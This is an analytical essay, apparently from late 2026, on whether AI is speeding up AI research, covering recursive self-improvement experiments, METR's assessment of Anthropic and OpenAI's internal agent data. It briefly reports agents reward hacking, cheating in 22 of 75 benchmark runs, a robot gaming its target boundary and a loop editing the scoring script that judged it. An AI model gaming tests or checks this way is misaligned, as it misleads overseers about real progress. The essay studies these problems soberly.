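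This fits awkwardly with Anthropic's reason for its next-step test. Anthropic describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next, and presents the test as a measure of the judgment those decisions require. If that is right, judgment is needed beyond the small share of time that researchers spend setting direction, and agents need it throughout the work people delegate to them.

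In GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, the agent made its mistake when it set a limit and interpreted the result, so a person could have chosen an excellent question and still received a false answer. To guard against such mistakes, someone would have to check the details of each experiment as well as its goal.

Suppose each agent produces twenty results a week and a researcher needs an hour to check each one. A researcher who spent forty hours a week checking could keep up with two agents. If the agents could reliably identify the one result in ten that needed a closer look, the same researcher could keep up with twenty agents. This tenfold increase would not require the agents to have any original ideas.

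The reply is stronger for a laboratory that keeps its researchers. Redwood Research expects very fast engineers with mediocre taste to speed up AI research considerably, and the METR and Epoch results don't contradict this. People can also check the results of many experiments in minutes, as they could with the training jobs. In a process without people, the agents would have to notice when their own experiments had gone wrong.

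## Agents that improve agents

An agent that does AI research well can help build a better agent. For the process to be recursive, the better agent must also be better at making improvements, which is the third premise of the case for recursive self-improvement. Researchers can test this by having agents rewrite agents, and many have recently tried. By mid-October 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng had found 173 preprints with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, 106 of which had appeared since the start of September.

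*RSI-Env* (2026) compared a model that improved itself with two stronger models that tried to improve it, and neither approach was consistently better. Ordinary benchmarks may therefore not show how good a model is at improving other models. The stronger models may also have stopped too early. In two of the setups, every model had 30 hours, but the weaker model used at least 24.9 and one of the stronger ones used about 1.2.

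### How to test an improver

Suppose version 1 of an agent improves a system, and version 2 then improves it further. Comparing the two gains is weak evidence of which version is the better improver, because they started from different systems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example of two systems that have the same score, but any improver would raise the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. If version 1 worked on the first and version 2 on the second, version 2 would look eight times as good without being any better. A better improver may also achieve less than its predecessor, because the predecessor has already made the easy improvements. Running the same loop for more rounds doesn't solve the problem.

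The swap test does, because both versions start from the same system with the same budget. Researchers also have to measure the results on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes. If *g*(*s*, *I*) is the average gain that improver *I* makes from starting system *s*, version 2 is the better improver of that system when

*g*(*s*, *I*₂) > *g*(*s*, *I*₁)

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that version 2's own gain must be positive. Otherwise an improver could pass just by doing less damage than its predecessor.

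An agent's changes have to be tested on new tasks because noisy scores can lead a harness to keep ones that do nothing. If an agent proposes 99 useless changes and the harness keeps each one that beats the best score so far, it will keep about four on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2), even though their expected gain on new tasks is zero.

A more common experiment compares a run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed. Researchers used this method to test the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change itself only after proving the change beneficial. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the Darwin version tests each change instead and keeps an archive of varied agents for later changes to build on.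 *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cautions that systems of this kind may still propose and judge changes by a fixed procedure.

More recently, *SelfSearch* (2026) found that keeping the improver fixed lowered success on a coding benchmark by 1.7 points with one model and 2.9 with another. Letting the improver change therefore seems to help over a whole run. But the improvers in the two runs are soon working on different systems, so this is weaker evidence than a swap test.

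### AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI built AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to raise a score by editing code. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The tasks include training models, solving optimisation puzzles and improving other agents' harnesses.

The outer agent can change almost everything in the research agent's harness, including its prompts, memory, and methods for choosing which attempt to develop and which solution to submit. It cannot change the language models, the budget for each task, or the rule for accepting a rewrite. The research agent sees a public score while it works, but a rewrite must raise the average score on private data to be accepted.

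The outer agent, which made every rewrite in the main run, was Weco's production agent, developed by its engineers over two years. Each rewrite started from the last accepted version, but the outer agent never changed. The main run could therefore show that an agent can repeatedly improve another agent, but not that the improved agent was better at improving agents.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the harness accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the production agent's 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. These counts are weak evidence by themselves, since about four useless rewrites could have passed by luck. Results on four benchmarks that played no part in the selection are much stronger:

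| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench Lite (machine-learning contests, mean percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| ALE-Bench Lite (optimisation contests, mean performance) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| FML-Bench (research code, mean improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

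The final agent clearly improved on its starting point, but that starting point was a deliberately simplified version of an older Weco agent. Compared with the production agent, it was well ahead on ALE-Bench and tied on FML-Bench, while the difference on MLE-Bench was about the size of the statistical error. The dramatic weather result comes from only one task and three runs.

A good engineer might have made many of the accepted changes. The original agent always developed its highest-scoring attempt and reread its entire history at every step. The final agent alternates between five strategies and reads a short summary instead, which makes its prompts up to about fifty times shorter. Another change fixed a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one crashed. The fix was useful, but it may explain part of the rise in the private score. It also means that code the loop wrote could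 affect the test used to evaluate it.

Reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for this. Srikanth and colleagues tested 38 combinations of a GPU kernel and a model to train with it, and counted a result as hacking if, during training, the kernel crashed or lost more than half of its speed gain. The production agent's rate was 39%, a difference of only about three cases from the final agent. The researchers do not know which rewrites caused the fall.

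They then ran a swap test, called the ignition test, to compare two outer agents. They ran the outer loop six times for 50 steps each, always starting from the version accepted at step 47. Three runs used that version as the outer agent, and three used the production agent. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. Runs with the newer agent got close to their final score after about 20 steps, and runs with the production agent after about 40.

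Srikanth and colleagues call this result inconclusive. They claim that an agent can make its own research more efficient and that the gains carry over to new tasks. They claim only that the new agent was not obviously worse at improving agents, not that it was better. The final scores may also be a poor way to compare the two agents, because both groups finished within 0.004 of the original run's 0.778 and may have been near the limit of what this harness and model could score. If so, the number of steps needed to reach a given score would be more informative, but the comparison would still take more than three runs of each agent.

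### Swap tests with clearer results

The census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng includes the four swap tests with matched budgets and three other studies that compared improvers from the same start but did not state that the budgets were equal. The later improver won in six of these seven studies. The exception was STOP, an early system whose rewritten improver helped when it used GPT-4 but not when it used the weaker models GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

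*Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (2026) compared how much an original improver and its updated version improved the same starting agent. The original added 5.7 percentage points and the updated version added 6.9. The updated version's gain was higher in all five repetitions, so its advantage, though small, is unlikely to be due to luck.

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model does the tasks, judges the results and improves how the work is organised. For each task, the model designs a team of copies of itself, specifying what each copy does and what it reports back. It then picks the team's best work and trains on it, and the cycle repeats with the trained model in all three roles. Lee and colleagues argue that the method allows continuous, recursive improvement because the trained model is better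 at judging results and improving how the work is organised.

Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, went through two cycles. On three research tasks held back from training, two outside models preferred the first new version's work to the original's 53.9% of the time, and the second version's to the first's 60.8% of the time. Agreement between the model's verdicts and those of the outside judges also rose from 73% to 93%.

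In the swap test, the original model carried out its own plans and those of the first new version. The new version's plans won 64% of the comparisons. Since the same model carried out every plan, the new version had evidently become better at planning. But eight of the twelve tasks were also sources of training data, so the test is weaker evidence of better planning for unfamiliar work.

The claim that the gains are growing is weaker. Two cycles and three test tasks are very little evidence of a trend, and the win rates of 53.9% and 60.8% don't measure how much better the work became. GPT-5.5 both wrote the tasks and served as one of the two outside judges. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that results were flat on the two benchmarks scored by a program. On one, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score went from 37.3% to 35.2%, which is within the noise.

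### How quickly the gains flatten

In *CoEvoBench*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after the first improvement. They gave five leading models 24 hours and four GPUs to improve a small base model on coding, computer-use and customer-service tasks. Each leading model could change the base model's weights, its harness or both, whereas earlier tests of agents as researchers usually allowed changes to only one. Separate tasks determined the final score.

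GPT-6 Astra did best, raising the average score from 1.1% to 31.2%. That is 83% of the way to the score of a version trained by the base model's developer and run in a well-designed harness. Claude Opus 5 got 64% of the way, and the other three each got less than a third of the way.

In a typical successful run, the first version the model tested accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain. That first gain was the largest in 25 of 28 successful runs, and later versions beat the previous best less and less often. In the longest run, Astra tested 16 versions, and only two of those tested after its early gains beat the previous best.

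This pattern comes partly from the design. The starting systems scored close to zero in deliberately minimal harnesses, so the first repairs were bound to help a lot. But the runs flattened while there was still room to improve, at least on terminal tasks, where Astra's systems averaged 24% and the reference system scored 46%.

Changing both the weights and the harness made later progress harder, because improving one could undo an earlier improvement to the other. In one run, Astra trained weights that solved five more tasks than the original ones. It then improved the harness, after which the trained weights solved four fewer tasks than the originals until Astra retrained them. Xiao and colleagues also found, across 35 systems, that trained weights depended on their harness. When they moved the trained weights into the reference harness, the average score fell from 19.8% to 2.6%, although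 that harness was better for the developer's model.

The weaker models also learned less from their results. When training failed to help on terminal tasks, Qwen3.8-max gathered more data and trained again, while Astra gave up training after one bad comparison and submitted the original weights. On average, Kimi K3 ran 6.9 training jobs per attempt and Astra ran 2.0, but the weights Astra submitted improved performance by more than four times as much. Agents in the shadow evaluations also lacked this kind of research judgment.

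Gains also flattened in other experiments. In one study from the census, on heart recordings, three successive rounds raised scores on outside benchmarks by 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points. *RSIGym* (2026) raised the budget from $500 to $1,000 in four cases. Three of them improved, but two of those gained less than three percentage points.

Neither rising nor flattening gains prove whether the improver is still getting better, because the system it works on has also changed. In CoEvoBench, the model doing the research never changed, so the benchmark shows how hard it is to keep improving a system with a fixed improver. A recursive process would need its improver to get better fast enough to overcome that difficulty.

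### Whether the gains carry over

An improver that has learned only how to raise one score will be of little use in the next round, when the problem is different. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, tested this with six games, which let them generate new tasks at a chosen difficulty. Three methods each improved an agent on one game at a time, giving 18 cases, while the underlying model stayed the same. The researchers measured the share of the possible gain that each agent had achieved:

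share gained = (new score − old score) / (reference score − old score)

Scores improved in 16 of the 18 cases on new tasks of the same difficulty, in 14 on harder versions and in 9 on a different game that needed similar skills. One agent that had practised only a combat game did better at a farming game than an agent that had practised farming. But with all three methods, practising one puzzle game made agents slightly worse at a related one. The gains are evidently not just memorised answers, but they don't reliably carry over to a new kind of task.

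The three methods kept 915 separate changes between them. About 88% altered prompts or memory, and 12% altered the rest of the harness. None altered the improver, although one method, HyperAgents, had permission to rewrite all of its code. When Xu and colleagues explicitly allowed the improver to evolve in a variant of the method, between 20% and 45% of the changes it kept were to the improver. That variant scored 1.326 on the combat game with an evolving improver and 1.207 with a fixed one. HyperAgents had achieved the best score, 1.433, without changing its improver.

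### What people still fix

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, write that recent systems show recursive self-improvement is "no longer speculative". They mean that agents now rewrite their own harnesses and generate their own training data, which is true. But people still decide a great deal in advance:

| System | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's harness | Goal, test, language model |
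| AIDE² | The research agent's harness | Goal, tasks, budget, language models, outer agent in the main run |
| CoEvoBench | A small model's weights and harness | Goal, test, budget, the model doing the research |
| SelfImprove-Bench | Prompts, memory, harness and sometimes the improver | Games, scoring, language model |
| Multi-Agent Self-Supervision | The model's weights, its plans and its own judgments | Tasks, harness, number of cycles |

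If the language model is fixed, the system can improve only as far as the best possible harness allows. Training the model removes that limit, but a model that chooses which of its own work to learn from, as in Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, may learn to repeat its own mistakes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a similar system in which a model's approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%.

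Most researchers avoid this by choosing goals that a program can check. Tan and colleagues did not let their system, MetaRSI, change its final test. They counted 55 working improvement loops in 22 fields, and in 53 of them the test was a program, a simulation or the reproduction of a known result. They found no such loop in history, philosophy, economics or clinical decision-making, although models contain a lot of knowledge about these subjects.

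### What checking costs

Judging a rewrite takes much more work than writing one. In AIDE², grading each new agent meant running it on every task several times. The ignition test involved about 300 rewrites, three times as many as the main run, and its result was still unclear.

The number of runs needed grows quickly as the difference gets smaller. Suppose final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a true advantage of 0.01 would take about 16 runs with each outer agent, and detecting an advantage half that size would take about 63. At AIDE²'s pace, a 50-step run takes about four days, so even the easier comparison, with 32 runs in total, would need about 128 days of running time. Using more computers to do the runs in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total cost.

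Most of the cost of a swap test must come from running the improvement loop repeatedly, because testing one finished agent on MLE-Bench, ALE-Bench and WeatherBench costs at most $875 at the spending limits Srikanth and colleagues set. This probably explains why, of the 90 studies in the census that call their own systems recursively self-improving, 73% ran the loop once or did not state how often they ran it.

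Skipping the checks can let false improvements through. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite experiments by Sun and colleagues in which up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under existing methods were false. A stricter statistical rule reduced this to zero, but such a rule cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing. A robotics system in the census ran for 123 rounds and accepted only changes that passed several tests, yet it never completed its target task. The robot had learned to stop exactly on the boundary of the area that counted as reaching the object.

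Deliberate cheating adds to the work of checking results. Xiao and colleagues had an agent audit the full record of every run with their main model, then confirmed each violation themselves. They found cheating in 22 of 75 runs, none of them Astra's. Honest runs also needed checking. In one, Astra's final system solved 42 of the 51 tasks it had used to compare versions, but only 22 of 51 new ones.

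### The surveys' verdict

Chen, Wang and Qu, in their survey of 1,250 papers, conclude that open-ended self-improvement is still limited in every respect that researchers can measure.

Chen and colleagues say that systems can't yet continue alone, mainly because nobody has an automatic test for the judgments this would require, such as what to work on and what counts as an improvement. People remain the final check until models can make those judgments reliably.

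The best reply is that improvement can be recursive without being open-ended. A company can keep setting the goals while its agents get better at reaching them, and the later improver has outperformed the earlier one in most swap tests so far. The studies also used small models and short runs, so their results may understate what a company could do with its strongest model and far more computing power.

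AI has become better at improving AI in a few controlled settings, but these results don't establish that the process can sustain itself. The clearest advantages of later improvers over earlier ones are only a few points, usually from a single comparison, and researchers are more likely to publish a win than a tie. Compounding requires the advantage to grow. Lee and colleagues come closest to reporting such growth, but they ran only two cycles and did a swap test on only the first.

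## What has happened inside the AI companies

Most experiments on agents that improve agents have used small models and short runs. AI companies can use their strongest models in their own research for months, so if AI has begun to speed up its own development anywhere, the effect should be largest at these companies. But they hold nearly all the evidence and decide how much to publish.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

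The most thorough outside investigation so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which appeared on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's own list of what it saw, which also includes the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

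METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the team also had some disagreements.

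The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore gained about as much on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

METR calls a task "well-specified" if a program or a language model can grade it. The estimate covers how fast models are improving at the kind of work agents already do best, so it could be right even if the models' research judgment had barely improved. METR lists this as one way it could be overstating the acceleration, and says the link between benchmark scores and broader ability is uncertain.

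### How firm the doubling is

METR repeated the AECI calculation with other reasonable choices of method and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, and it offers two explanations for this lower result. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison would understate its progress.

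A sceptical reading comes from nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun that year and still updated. Progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar doubling in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up on top of the first, one might expect some company to be improving at four times the original rate, but each company sped up only once. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same change that OpenAI went through a year earlier.

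The suggestion fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others, and METR's view that something other than AI assistance probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It explains less well why METR, after seeing the private data, thinks AI is the main reason progress is still fast a year later.

Anthropic's progress may instead have jumped once, when it built the larger Mythos models, and otherwise continued at much the same rate. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support this view, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to allow for both a jump and a change of pace. This version also fitted the data well, with growth after the jump at 1.63 times the earlier rate, or 1.69 times if the faster growth began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos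 Preview. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently become twice as fast.

The acceleration remains under all of these readings. But the error bars on individual models are wide, and a few scores aren't enough to tell a steady doubling from a jump followed by a smaller increase.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. (This matches 80% of a doubling on a log scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra speed would give 1.8.) METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which would have been the most obvious other explanation.

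Even people who can see what is happening do not all attribute it to AI. dprkay counted eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment, two of whom mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that the published text describes only as a "redacted non-AI factor". Cotra points out that METR's reasons for its own judgment are also redacted.

METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. If the doubling is real, it therefore comes from people and agents working together, which fits the middle view that AI is a powerful tool people still direct.

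Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of METR's key evidence. METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and several intermediate measures. Such estimates could show much more directly than a benchmark index whether research was going faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

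METR disclosed two details that affect how far to trust that judgment. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. This limits what METR could say about safety more than what it could say about speed. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions, an ongoing problem for any evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill.

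### The threshold for "dramatic" acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is a doubling of its earlier pace, with AI as a plausible cause. In April 2026, the company said that the effect of AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling. In August, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Mowshowitz reports a September estimate that the speed-up was 1.5 times or more. According to Cotra, by early November the company said in the papers for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

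The private version of the August statement was more tentative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

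METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also judges that, overall, the public report understated the acceleration.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so arguing over which side of the line Anthropic was on in July seems pointless. The public wording matters more, because it made an uncertain estimate sound like a clear "no". The policy also leaves unclear whether AI has to account for all of the doubling or just most of it. If AI's own contribution is 1.7, AI has not doubled the pace by itself, and whether Anthropic has crossed the line depends on which reading is right.

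In August, Anthropic became less confident that it was still below the threshold because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test can't show how much the latest one improved.

### Counting code and asking staff

Before METR's assessment, outsiders mostly had to rely on weaker indicators. The best known is that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

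METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out how large the real gain could be. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, an increase in code by a factor *M* then raises a researcher's output by

*M*^0.5

For *M* = 8, that is about 2.8. For an eightfold increase, the estimate depends very little on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and writing. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, the estimate falls to between about 2.3 and 2.7.

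AI also tends to write longer programs. In an early-2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If the factor at Anthropic were 1.83, a figure Kwa calls "sketchy", the eightfold increase would shrink to 4.4-fold and the gain in output to about twofold. Some of the code may also have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

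The timing suggests that longer programs are not the main reason output rose. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and later models' code was not noticeably wordier. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, although others at METR disagree.

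A gain of this size for each researcher would speed up the company's progress by less, because progress also depends on computing power. With one plausible weighting of researcher productivity and computing power, Kwa finds that a 2.8-fold gain would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. The company could therefore be producing eight times as much code while progressing slightly less than twice as fast.

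Staff surveys have reported even larger gains. In March 2026, the median employee in Anthropic's survey reported a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood thinks this very unlikely. By November, Cotra was citing informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold gain, close to the labour speed-up Cotra infers from METR's assessment.

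There is good reason to distrust such reports. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, and METR (2026) thinks developers probably did gain from AI by early 2026. But it could not measure the gain well, because lower pay changed which developers took part in its later trial, and those who ran several agents at once could not say reliably how long each task had taken.

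METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to measure gains in speed separately from gains in value. Someone might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may be worth very little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

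Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. Also, only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents were thinking about speed rather than value. If so, and if the ratio between gains in speed and gains in value is the same at Anthropic as in METR's survey, a reported fourfold gain would mean 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value. That is close to Kwa's estimate from the code, although both calculations are rough. In an earlier review, METR (2026) warned that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

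### OpenAI's uneven picture

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how its researchers use agents. In September it said it had built an automated research intern, meeting a deadline it had set a year before. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. It also expects overall progress to rise by less than its measures of activity, because many other things could slow research down.

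In November, OpenAI followed this with a post on the "jagged frontier", meaning that agents can be very good at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. OpenAI estimated how often agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), its estimates were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both tasks have fairly clear tests of success, so a clear test does not guarantee that agents will do well.

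Success rates rose quickly between March and October. They are also detailed enough to give a rough time horizon, if METR's curve is drawn through the two points for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

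Two points are very few for a curve, and the 80% figures extend it well beyond the data, but the pattern is still informative. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months Faisal reported for METR's latest tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved because the gains were proportionally larger on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve.

By the same curve, agents in October would finish a three-day task without help about one time in six. OpenAI's claim to have a research intern requires only that the system can do such tasks under human direction, so the claim can be true even if people have to step in on most attempts.

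OpenAI is clearly willing to pay for this help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent time a day. By dprkay's reading of an OpenAI graph, a researcher at the 90th percentile used about $7,500 worth a day in mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. This spending shows that OpenAI expects a return, but it doesn't measure what the agents produce. If OpenAI's internal rates are far below its public prices, these figures also overstate what the agents cost it.

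### Is internal work really 33 times harder?

Naam uses OpenAI's figures, along with similar data on work inside Google from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, to argue that benchmarks give a wildly optimistic picture of agents. Naam finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam also calculates a larger gap. The best models on 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the sixteen minutes in the table above, so Naam's reading of OpenAI's data looks sound. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare the same models on both sides.

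The two sides still differ in almost everything else. For one thing, Naam estimated the benchmark horizons by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR horizon, rather than measuring them directly, so an error in the conversion would change the ratio.

The human times may differ even more. METR times people who are new to a project. OpenAI uses estimates of how long a task would take a person, and if that person is one of its own researchers, they already know the code. In the small comparison that Witkin cites, maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than METR's outsiders. If OpenAI's staff have the same advantage, a task that METR would call six hours long might count as about an hour or less at OpenAI. That alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

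METR and OpenAI also count success differently. An agent on METR's suite succeeds if its work passes a test. In OpenAI's data, the agent has to finish without human help, so one that stops to ask a sensible question might count as a failure. Naam also discusses the objection that some requests may be impossible as stated. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would be very short however capable it was.

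These differences affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one, because the curve is so flat. Naam's finding that the gap is widening probably also depends on using the 80% horizon. The table suggests that at 50%, internal horizons have been growing at closer to the benchmark rate.

So Naam is comparing unlike things, and the factor of 33 does not measure how much harder real work is. But some of the differences matter, because a company that wants agents to run its research needs them to cope with vague requests and finish without help. By that standard, agents in OpenAI's own data failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, and no correction to the human times changes that. Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell without comparable data from it.

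### A measure that does not saturate

Because benchmarks become less useful over time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies compare their models by pretraining loss. A model reads text it has never seen and gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. A model that always gave the correct one a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51.

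OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

This is a far bigger change than METR found at Anthropic, and it largely avoids the problem of new benchmarks replacing old ones, because the text stays the same. But the two multiples measure different things. Nobody knows how much better at research a model becomes when its loss falls by 0.1, and loss reflects only the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement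 learning, a later stage of training.

The cause is also unclear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then succeeded with a model code-named Spud around March 2026, when the line bends. On this account, the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived at once, and OpenAI could quickly use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. gw considers this the leading explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

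A two-year backlog may not explain the whole change. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.12, as much as five years at the old rate. However, if OpenAI was stuck for much of 2022–2025, the old rate was unusually low, and part of the sevenfold increase is a return to normal. Outsiders can't separate this effect from AI's help using the record alone. They would at least need to know how much computing power went into each model.

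Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record to give companies a shared measure for safety standards, even though this might help competitors, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. Lorica adds that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with contributions from AI. That is a forecast, and the loss record so far would look the same if people had done all the work.

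### Discoveries that outsiders can count

If agents greatly speed up research, public rates of discovery should rise. METR's August note *Q* (2026) looked for such a rise in every data series its staff could find, treating January 2026 as a likely turning point. Agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in computer security. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. The number of vulnerabilities in the more serious categories generally grew less, as did the number that attackers are known to have used.

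METR found some acceleration in mathematics, but had trouble measuring it. The number of new combinatorics papers nearly doubled from January to July, but that is a poor measure of their value. AI had helped settle three problems from well-known lists that year. OpenAI's 372 solved problems and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP came later, so the evidence from mathematics is much stronger now than it was in August.

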